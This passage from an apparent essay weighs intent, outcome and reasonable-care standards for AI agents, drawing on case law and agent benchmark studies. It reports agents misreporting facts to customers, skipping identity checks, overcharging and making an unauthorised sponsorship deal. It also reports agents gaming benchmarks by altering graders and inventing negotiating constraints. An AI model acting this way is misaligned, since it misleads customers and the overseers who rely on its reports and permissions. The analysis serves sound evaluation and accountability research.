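Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to apply the same test to constitutional claims. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that a law or official act doesn't violate equal protection just because it affects one race more. Challengers must show a discriminatory purpose, although unequal results can be evidence of one. The justices worried that a pure outcome test would cast doubt on a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing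 laws, many of which burden poorer people more.

The Court later defined purpose almost as this report defines intention. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil-service jobs when more than 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators could foresee that this would disadvantage women. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld the policy, holding that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy "because of" its effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them.

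An AI agent that screens job applicants can produce unfair outcomes that nobody intended. It might never see anyone's race but mark people down for gaps in employment or for living far from the office. If those features are more common in one group, the agent may select disproportionately few people from that group.

#### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference in selection rates is large enough to investigate. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

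Suppose a screening agent chooses 48 of 80 applicants from group A and 12 of 40 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is

$$\frac{12/40}{48/80} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.5$$

This is well below 0.8. With group A's rate unchanged, the agent would have had to choose at least 20 applicants from group B to pass.

The ratio can mislead when the numbers are small, so it helps to check whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, the agent chose 60 of 120 applicants, or half. If both groups really had a 50% chance of selection, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

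$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{80}+\frac{1}{40}\right)} \approx 0.097$$

The actual difference of 0.30 is about 3.1 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. If the agent had chosen 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The 1978 guidelines allow for this, so whether the ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't always settle whether there was disparate impact.

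Even a convincing gap doesn't settle the case. Under Title VII as amended in 1991, the applicants must normally identify the practice that causes the gap. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less impact. The outcome is therefore a reason to require an explanation. The gap also describes groups rather than individuals, so some of the 28 rejected applicants from group B may have had no chance under any sensible criteria.

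The two tests also lead to different remedies. A court can order an employer to change a practice that has an unlawful disparate impact, and can award back pay. But Title VII allows punitive damages, and compensatory damages for harms such as distress, only for intentional discrimination. Congress evidently thought that unequal results alone could justify repair and correction but not punishment.

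### The federal retreat from outcome tests

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination complaints, told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations it funds.

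Supporters of the order argue that outcome tests push employers towards the discrimination the tests are supposed to prevent. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to adjust them by race. Gaps between groups can also have many causes that the employer didn't create. Their best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them.

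Critics of the order reply that employers seldom announce a discriminatory purpose, so an intention test misses a lot of discrimination. They also argue that a pointless requirement can shut people out of work even when nobody meant it to, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did. Both arguments apply strongly to software. A screening agent may have no purpose concerning race, and a law that covers only intentional discrimination would hardly apply to it.

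The supporters are right that a fixed ratio makes a bad target, but that is mainly a reason not to treat the ratio as conclusive. Title VII lets an employer defend a requirement that predicts good work. Without the outcome test, nobody would have to ask whether an AI system's criteria predict anything.

The order binds federal agencies but can't repeal the 1991 amendments, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. The most closely watched one involving AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

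In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday, the company rather than its software, could be liable as an *agent* of the employers because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's position on Workday's liability a few months earlier, before the change of government. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

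### Does judging by results punish bad luck?

Keating borrows a story from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers named Fate and Fortune. Both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune looks back at the road in time, while Fate hits a motorcyclist, who is left in a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. The two drivers were equally careless, but only Fate is bankrupt. Strict liability seems even worse, because it could ruin someone who hadn't been careless at all.

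Defenders of outcome tests reply that ordering compensation is different from assigning blame. Somebody has to bear the motorcyclist's loss, and a court can order Fate to pay for it without concluding that Fate is a worse person than Fortune. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, describes it as almost undeniable that a person can owe compensation in English private law without being morally culpable. Ewing (2015), in *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited*, likewise thinks it implausible that people who pay damages in tort deserve to pay them because they are morally guilty.

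This reply isn't much comfort to someone who has just lost a house, because bankruptcy does the same harm whether or not anyone calls it blame. Keating's better answer is to charge the cost of accidents to the whole activity that produces them instead of to the individual who happened to be involved. He is writing about physical injuries, but the same reasoning applies to lost rent.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that unavoidable errors cause 0.2% of valid claims to fail and that each failure costs a tenant $1,500. A caseworker who handles 500 claims a year would cause an average of one such loss a year, with none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. If caseworkers had to pay personally, much of what they owed would depend on luck. A contractor whose agent handles 100,000 claims would expect about 200 losses, and if the errors are independent, the total would usually be within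 about 7% of that. The contractor could cover the expected $300,000 by charging $3 more per claim.

Firms that run AI agents are unusually able to pay for bad luck, because they operate at a scale where much of it averages out. This averaging depends on errors being independent. A faulty update could spoil thousands of claims in one afternoon, and the firm would then need insurance or large reserves.

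If spreading the loss is the main aim, it isn't obvious that the contractor should pay at all. In *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, Voyiakis (2020) discusses New Zealand's public insurance scheme, which covers the cost of many accidents without requiring the injured person to find a culprit. Voyiakis suggests that under such a scheme, people might not need to take personal responsibility for accidents that weren't their fault. Ewing raises a similar doubt about fairness. Charging a blameless defendant rather than an innocent victim seems less fair when the whole of society could share the cost.

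Honoré's principle gives the best reason to make the contractor pay first. The contractor chose to use the agent and keeps the profit when it succeeds, while taxpayers get no fee and tenants had no part in that choice. A public fund would still be useful when the contractor is insolvent, and the EU directive lets member states set one up for such cases.

### What results can't say about sanctions

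If people who want to judge entirely by results reply that compensation isn't blame, they can't also use it as punishment. Honoré himself says that blame and sanctions require "something more" than responsibility for an outcome, including the capacity to make a rational decision.

Two contractors might each compensate 200 tenants in a year. One had tested its agent thoroughly, but the agent made an error that no test would have found. The other had known for six months that its agent dropped claims that lacked payslips, and kept using it because the compensation cost less than the repair. The tenants suffered equally and received the same money. A regulator that wants to fine only one of the contractors can't tell from the payments which one to fine.

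The opposite problem arises when nobody is hurt, as with the lenient clerk. Ewing observes that tort law generally does not address risks that cause no harm, so no payment would draw a regulator's attention to that agent.

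## The case for judging conduct against an outside standard

In 1835 a Shropshire landowner named Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire, and for five weeks people warned him that his might. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, but this may have made things worse. The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed two cottages belonging to his neighbour, Vaughan.

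After Vaughan sued and won, Menlove asked for a new trial in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). He argued that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that if he had, he shouldn't have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The judges refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that such a rule would vary as much as the length of each person's foot, and that the jury was right to compare Menlove with "a man of ordinary prudence".

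Menlove's honesty was therefore no defence, but the fire alone wouldn't have made him liable either. Tindal accepted that someone who burns weeds near a boundary isn't liable if a gust he couldn't foresee carries the flames across. The court judged how Menlove behaved, given what he had reason to know.

In the four housing claims, this test gives the same verdicts as judging by aims, because the agent that aimed at payment also filed carefully. The verdicts differ only when an agent with a good aim files badly or one with a bad aim files well.

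Holding an AI agent to a standard it can't meet seems much less harsh than doing the same to a slow-witted person. The contractor chose the agent and could have chosen a better one or kept the work for its human staff.

### How much care is enough

"Ordinary prudence" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it precise came from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a tug crew in New York harbour adjusted the ropes on the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour. Six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and made up a story to explain his absence.

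In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking. He wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss if it happens (*L*) and the burden of preventing it (*B*). The owner is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it could expect to prevent:

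$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the housing agent could ask each tenant to confirm the rent figure before it files. Asking costs $0.40, counting computing and the tenant's time, and prevents a 0.1% chance of an error that would cost the tenant $900. The expected loss is

$$0.001 \times 900 = 0.90$$

If asking always prevents the error, the agent should ask, because asking costs 40 cents and prevents an expected loss of 90 cents. But if tenants tend to click "yes" without reading and so catch only 40% of the errors, asking prevents an expected loss of only 36 cents, which is less than it costs. An operator that adds confirmation requests everywhere may therefore gain little from them.

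Under the formula, software may have to meet a higher standard than people. A caseworker might need ten minutes to reread a claim, while an agent can do it in seconds for a cent or two. With *B* that low, a check is justified even when errors are rare.

*L* includes losses that fall on other people. One judge in Menlove's case thought Menlove had his insurance in mind when he said he would chance it. A contractor that earns a fee for each closed ticket is in a similar position, because the $900 is the tenant's money. If it counted only its own losses, it would never pay 40 cents to prevent that error.

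Hand's decision was much narrower than his formula. He held only that the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away. He didn't put numbers on any of the three variables, and courts rarely can. A dollar figure can also understate the loss, because one tenant who is short $900 may only miss a holiday while another may lose the flat.

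### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin apply the same approach to AI. They worry that software could escape rules about intention, and the clearest example is US defamation law. A politician who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that the politician committed a list of crimes, and nobody at the company that built it has seen the list. If the chatbot has no intentions, it can't have acted with malice. The politician suffers the same damage as if a newspaper had lied, but may have nobody to sue.

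Ayres and Balkin point out that the law already has two ways to deal with people whose minds courts can't read and with companies that have no single mind.

**An outside standard can ascribe an intention.** Tort law treats people as intending an injury if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

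An outside standard can measure conduct without considering intention. A careless driver is liable for failing to drive as a reasonable person would, whatever the driver was thinking. Similarly, under contract law, a party's words have the meaning a reasonable person would take from them.

For the refused claim, ascribing intention would mean adopting the fiction that the agent meant the housing office to refuse. That fiction is designed to erase the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it, which matters to anyone trying to predict what the agent will do next. A court can measure the agent's conduct without this fiction by comparing the filing with what a competent caseworker would have sent.

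Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for the law to give human defendants the benefit of their real state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats online understood that the words would put others in fear. A looser test might scare people out of lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to it. They also reject the argument that listeners have a right to hear what AI produces, since the law doesn't excuse a malicious human speaker just because people wanted to listen.

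The people who build these programs can be frightened, however. A company that fears defamation suits might make its chatbot refuse every question about a named person. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this objection by asking only for reasonable precautions. But their rule is stricter for software than for people. Where the law requires proof that a human defendant acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would require only proof that those who design, maintain and deploy a program failed to take reasonable care.

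The duties fall on people and firms at each stage:

- **Designers** should choose training material carefully, test the system, install filters and keep updating them. They should also warn users about risks, though a warning doesn't excuse a bad design.
- **Deployers** should supervise an AI agent as they would a human one. A firm that replaces its staff with software should not get a lower duty of care in exchange. If the work requires the highest care, as managing other people's money often does, the firm still owes that care.
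- **Users** should take care over what they ask for and check the answer before they publish it. Someone who asks a chatbot for damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, acts with actual malice.

The tenant in the housing example has hardly any duty under this scheme beyond giving honest answers. Most of the duty falls on the contractor and the developer.

Their copyright proposal shows what judging by conduct alone would mean. They suggest that an AI company should be able to claim fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, if it has taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, which might include filters that block near-copies and a process for removing works when owners complain. This would protect careful companies, but a novelist whose chapter slipped through a good filter would get nothing, whereas under strict liability the company would have to pay.

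### What should someone have foreseen?

Any standard of reasonable care depends on foresight, because nobody can guard against a danger they could not anticipate. *P* in Hand's formula is the probability of harm that a sensible person would have estimated beforehand. In *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), a water company escaped liability after an exceptionally severe frost damaged one of its fire-plugs and water flooded a house.

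Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents can act in ways that nobody programmed and that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee. Rane (2026) calls the resulting difficulty the "foreseeability paradox". If developers could use unpredictability as a defence, those with the least predictable agents would have the strongest defence.

Others see less of a problem. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that tort rules were made to be flexible and can handle harms from AI with some adjustment. In *AI Tort Liability*, MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, says the principles that US courts have used for a century are "fully capable" of handling these harms. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with more qualifications, as a way to govern the development and release of large AI models.

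Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how a court describes it. A court that asked whether anyone could foresee an agent mistaking a parking receipt for a payslip would excuse nearly everyone, while one that asked only whether the agent would sometimes make a mistake would excuse almost no one. Hand chose a description in between. It was enough for him that people working in haste in a busy harbour might do the job badly, whether or not the barge's owner could have predicted which rope would slip. By the same reasoning, a contractor should foresee that an agent under pressure to close tickets will sometimes file incomplete claims, even if the contractor can't predict how.

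Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, puts more of the responsibility on developers. He argues that opacity and unpredictability result from design choices and aren't inherent to advanced AI, because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making a system easy to interpret and predict. A developer that made that choice shouldn't then bear less responsibility because the system behaved unpredictably.

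Abungu's proposal concerns the stages of a negligence case, in which a court asks whether the defendant owed the victim a duty, whether it breached that duty and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm. According to the abstract published by LawAI, a legal research institute, he would leave the law alone where it already favours victims. At the duty stage, he would replace detailed inquiries into the facts with clear categories that favour victims. He would keep the detailed inquiries at the later stages so that liability doesn't become unlimited.

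This is persuasive about developers, at least where a more predictable design was available. It is less clear how it applies to a contractor that bought the agent and had no say in its design, though the contractor could still have tested it on incomplete claims. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, look for fault along the whole chain of firms for similar reasons. Abungu's proposal also covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help a tenant who lost rent money.

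### Tasks that succeed for the wrong reasons

The legal argument provides little evidence of how often an agent acts well but gets a bad result, or the reverse. Researchers have begun to measure this with *tau-bench*, a test in which an AI agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or an online shop and another model plays the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database, and its score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the right state.

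Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, through the airline and retail tasks four times each. They then examined what each agent had done on the way. Four checks compare one part of the record with another:

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | What the agent did, with the rules |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent told the customer about the rules, with the rules |
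| Data faithfulness | What the agent told the customer about a booking or order, with what the database returned |
| Execution consistency | What the agent claimed to have done, with what it did |

Cao and colleagues added two checks on service, which cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six checks gets a 1 or a 0. They then multiply the original result by all six:

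$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times I_3 \times I_4 \times I_5 \times I_6$$

*U* is 1 if the benchmark counted the task as a success. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so politeness and speed can't make up for an invented refund rule. Cao and colleagues use the term *corrupt success* for a task that passes the benchmark but fails this gate.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate after the gate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
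|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi by the ordinary score but clearly loses to it after the gate is applied. Reliability falls even further. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four attempts without a violation.

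Some of these violations would matter a lot to a customer. In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, and then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. The benchmark gave GPT-5 full marks because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another task, Kimi booked the right flight but told the passenger it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69.

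Someone who judges by results could fairly object that a passenger turning up six hours early and a customer overpaying are bad results. The benchmark missed them because it mostly checked the database rather than what happened to people. Much of Cao and colleagues' evidence therefore counts against narrow measures of success, and a fuller measure would catch some of the same cases. It still wouldn't catch the false Gold note if the human colleague happened to check the account. Only comparing the note with the database would show what the agent had done.

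### Can another model judge the conduct?

GPT-5 judged all the checks that needed judgement, including those on its own runs. To test its judgements, Cao and colleagues compared the agent's actions with an official list for two kinds of error involving actions the task didn't call for. The comparison confirmed about 90% of the judge's findings. People checked another 150 of its assessments and agreed with 89%. The researchers also read all 131 airline cases that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them. Some of the false alarms were quibbles over wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable".

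That is fairly good evidence that most of the reported violations happened. It doesn't show how many the judge missed, because the judge had already flagged all 131 cases. If GPT-5 misses the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, its own 27% could be too low. The false-alarm rate was about the same for all three models, so false alarms don't seem to have put the other two at a disadvantage.

The benchmark has faults of its own. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a flight, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and eventually offered her a new booking. The program playing the customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could book anything. The benchmark scored this as a success only because no booking was made, since it would have penalised any change to the database. The judge then marked GPT-5 down for promising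 a booking it hadn't made. Cao and colleagues trace that failure to the program playing the customer and describe GPT-5's service as arguably the best in the set. GPT-5's one real violation was trying to transfer the customer to a colleague after she had refused.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts, averaged over 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Reading the logs can therefore show that an agent was wrongly marked as failing, as well as that it did something wrong. Tau-bench has several versions, and the faults may not all apply to Cao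 and colleagues' runs, but they are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

### Serious violations and silly ones

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher rate of violations in *Willful Disobedience*. They built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's instructions and then looks for breaches in the agent's record. They applied it to 424 records from a successor to tau-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on 58 tasks, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them, or 83%.

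Most customers wouldn't care about many of those violations. In by far the most common one, the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flights that clashed with others. The agent cancelled them, but broke a rule against subjective comments by telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

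But the same record also shows that the agent never checked that the cancellations had gone through, a lapse that could have hurt her. Her refunds came to $5,005. If a cancellation failed silently just once in 10,000 times and cost her the whole amount, the expected loss would be about 50 cents, while a database lookup costs almost nothing. By Hand's formula, the agent should have checked, whereas its remark about the itinerary carried no expected loss.

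The tool found a more worrying pattern in OpenAI's o4-mini, which skipped a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account. The other two models never skipped the check, although all three had similar benchmark scores. A company choosing by score alone might have picked the model most likely to let a stranger cancel a customer's flight.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The scoring problem doesn't depend on the model, because inspecting the final database won't reveal that an agent skipped an identity check.

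Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of counting violations. One mistake can break two overlapping rules and count against the agent twice. Developers who get an alert for every chatty remark will soon stop reading alerts. Following the rules also predicted success only weakly. On a 100-point scale for following rules about their messages, agents averaged 70 on tasks they completed and 57 on tasks they failed.

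### Does a win count as a win?

Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting every unforeseen shortcut to the right answer as a success, because a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice and a shortcut may work only in the test. They cite agents that got good scores by finding the answers online, reading future versions of the code they were supposed to fix, or altering the program that graded them, none of which would have helped a customer.

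Their own study of the airline logs gives a more ordinary example. In 13 of the tasks they considered sound, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the company's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same overall reliability, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, a difference that would matter to an airline.

This defence of standards relies on prediction, as does part of the case for judging by aims. But judging by standards has a practical advantage, because an investigator can find an improper refund in a log without first settling what the agent was trying to do. The logs may also be cheap to search. AgentPex evaluated each record in a little over two minutes for about two cents, although somebody still has to read what it finds.

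### Who should write the checklist?

The usual complaint about standards is that they reward box-ticking. For example, the housing agent could satisfy a rule to request missing documents by sending every tenant an incomprehensible form letter. The tenant would still lose the money, even though the request would be in the log.

A better rule would start from the risk to the tenant. An auditor could check that the tenant had a realistic chance to supply the payslips before the deadline, rather than just that the agent sent a letter. There would be strict rules for serious risks and none for harmless habits. Cao and colleagues' gate currently treats every violation as equally disqualifying, but they suggest weighting violations by risk as a next step. Under trust law, trustees are already judged on whether they invested prudently, not on whether the investments rose. Experiments can test whether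 people decide better when they know that someone will review their procedure.

Setting good rules by risk depends on somebody having measured results, because nobody can estimate how often a missing payslip leads to a refusal without finding out what happened to earlier tenants. Even a good standard can't cover everything. Cao and colleagues note that their policy checks need written rules, and that even then the checks miss experts' unwritten norms.

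A deeper problem with using these studies as evidence for an outside standard is that Cao and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues took their rules from the documents that the agent's operator gave it. Those rules may serve the operator, just as a standard written by Menlove might have served him. If the housing contractor told its agent never to delay a ticket by chasing documents, an agent that filed without payslips would comply perfectly.

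Kirgis and colleagues recommend that deployers set the targets for safety checks because they know their industry, their customers and the rules they work under. Deployers probably do have this knowledge. The contractor will see the refusals first and know which documents go missing. But it also pays for each extra check and doesn't bear the tenant's loss.

Industry custom isn't a safe substitute for an outside standard. Hand cited an 1843 case in which a judge held the owners of an unattended schooner liable after it broke loose in Provincetown Harbor, even though leaving ships unattended was customary there. But Hand left open whether custom might decide if barges could be left unattended at night.

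Legislators can set a general duty and leave the details to others. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, with risk-management programmes and impact assessments. LawAI reported that the state had delayed these provisions until at least June 2026. Courts can define such a duty case by case, as the jury did for Menlove, but only after harm has occurred.

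The housing office is the obvious body to set the minimum for housing claims. It knows why it refuses claims, and it could ask tenants which failures hurt them most. But every refused claim saves it money, so someone independent should be able to review the minimum it sets. The contractor could still draft the checklist, but it shouldn't have the final say on how short it is.

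## The case for using different evidence for different questions

A good filing checklist settles only part of what the housing office must decide after a claim fails. The office also has to get the tenant's rent paid, consider whether to fine the contractor, and work out whether the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

The office has several verdicts to reach, so it may be a mistake to ask whether aims, results or conduct should decide them all. US employment law already uses different evidence for different questions. Unequal results can force an employer to change a practice, but punitive damages require proof of intent. The same approach could work for AI agents if someone can work out which facts are relevant to each question.

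### What courts use intention for

Gervais and Nay argue that courts use intent to decide whether a commitment binds, how much blame someone deserves and when to impose heavier duties, and that they look at different facts for each decision. On their account, courts have never treated intent as just a description of what was in somebody's head.

*Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) concerned whether a Virginia man named Zehmer had committed to selling his farm. He had signed a note over drinks selling it for $50,000, but later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale regardless of his private intention, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

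In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), blame depended on what the defendant intended. A scrap collector had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing that the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge hadn't let the jury decide whether he meant to steal. The jurors would have had to infer his intent from the circumstances, such as his working in daylight and in plain view.

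In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he had acted intentionally if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. Gervais and Nay think this tort rule treats near-certain foresight as intention because both mark conduct as unusually risky. A finding of intention can bring wider liability, fewer defences and punitive damages.

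None of these tests could replace the others. If courts used Zehmer's test for theft, Morissette could go to prison because a reasonable onlooker took him for a thief. If they used Morissette's test for contracts, anyone who regretted a sale could claim to have been joking.

### A sponsorship nobody approved

The same split appears when an AI agent makes a deal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

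Gervais and Nay argue that people who delegate discretion bear the risk of how the agent uses it, and that the other party has a strong case if it reasonably relied on the agent. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the means. On that view, the firm that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step may have to bear the cost.

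These positions mostly answer different questions. Whether the organisers could hold Heyneman to the deal depends on what he had led them to believe, so the evidence is what they saw. The product's settings and the log of the agent's steps are the evidence for who should finally bear the cost, because that depends on who could have stopped the agent. A court could in principle enforce the deal and still make the software firm reimburse Heyneman.

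Yao wants courts to rely on that log rather than the mental states of the user or the model, which he calls "dead ends". A court would check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without asking. The sponsorship was an unauthorised means to Heyneman's own goal. If the agent had replaced that goal with a new one, Yao would release Heyneman from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

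But asking whether a step served the user's goal or a different one is asking about functional intention. Yao is still asking about intention, though he has found a useful and practical place to look for it.

### When to treat an agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay distinguish an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. They add a third layer, *governance*, which covers arrangements that manage risk and compensate people, such as regulation and insurance. A city could require its contractors to insure tenants against mishandled claims without deciding whether an agent intended anything.

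For attribution, they propose that courts weigh five factors:

- how far the agent chose its own steps without human control
- whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles
- whether its designers made it in a way that predictably wins people's trust
- whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did
- whether it works in a risky field or with vulnerable people.

Only initiative and persistence are evidence of what the agent was aiming at. A developer's inability to explain the agent is a good reason to make the developer prove more, and the presence of children among its users is a good reason to demand more care, but neither shows that the agent had an aim. A court could impose both requirements without finding one. Someone trying to predict what the agent will do next should ignore both factors.

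Gervais and Nay accept that their factors don't establish intent in any deep sense. They want each finding to hold only for a particular legal purpose, so conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. This limit is also part of their answer to critics who think that attributing intentions to software effectively makes it a legal person. They add that liability still falls on a person or firm, and that the software gains no right to sue or own property.

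Another experiment tested how agents behave when they can improvise. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, one agent tried to keep the price down and the other tried to raise revenue. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, but the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

This is useful evidence about what people who deploy such agents can foresee. Gervais and Nay think that continuing without safeguards could eventually count as recklessness, and that refusing to run available tests could count as wilful blindness. The result needs to be replicated, though, because Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human steering.

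### Looking for intention in the people who built the agent

Another approach leaves the agent's aims alone and looks for intention in the people around it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, starts from the fact that nobody can train a machine-learning system without first choosing what it should optimise. He describes five layers of human choice, which would look something like this in the housing example:

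| Layer | What people choose | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | The developer rewards finished tasks, whether or not they helped anyone |
| 1. Training | Examples and feedback | The developer never includes a claim with missing papers |
| 2. Deployment | Instructions, users and safeguards | The contractor sets a target for closed tickets |
| 3. Use | The request and the information supplied | The tenant forgets to upload the payslips |
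| 4. Aftercare | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The contractor ignores the refusals |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice belonged to this person or firm, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility they should bear.

His best example comes from health care. Researchers found that a tool for deciding which patients needed extra help was biased against Black patients, who had to be sicker than white patients to get the same access. Similar tools affect about 200 million people a year in the United States. The designers had used past health costs as a stand-in for health needs, which could go wrong without anyone being malicious. Tracing the fault to the choice of objective shows who should answer for it and what they should change.

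Few developers choose a particular harmful sentence, so Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific their intention was. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Take an ordinary die, and suppose somebody gets hurt whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The first roll can be anything and the next four must match it:

$$\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{1296} \approx 0.08\%$$

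(Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the chance of rolling one particular number five times in a row.) If 100,000 customers each roll the die five times, its maker should expect about 77 injuries, though the maker can't know which customers will get hurt.

Taken literally, the test from *Garratt v. Dailey* would make all 77 injuries intentional, since the die maker was practically certain that some would happen. It would also mean that every carmaker intends road deaths. The American Law Institute avoids this result in its current restatement of tort law by advising courts to limit the test to a particular victim or a small group of people in one place. Hilbert likewise treats the die maker as reckless or negligent, depending on what it could foresee.

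He therefore uses "intention" very broadly. People made deliberate choices at every layer, but he bases much of their responsibility on what they knew or should have known would result. That may be the right basis for liability, but it makes his claim that the chain of human intention is "never broken" weaker than it sounds.

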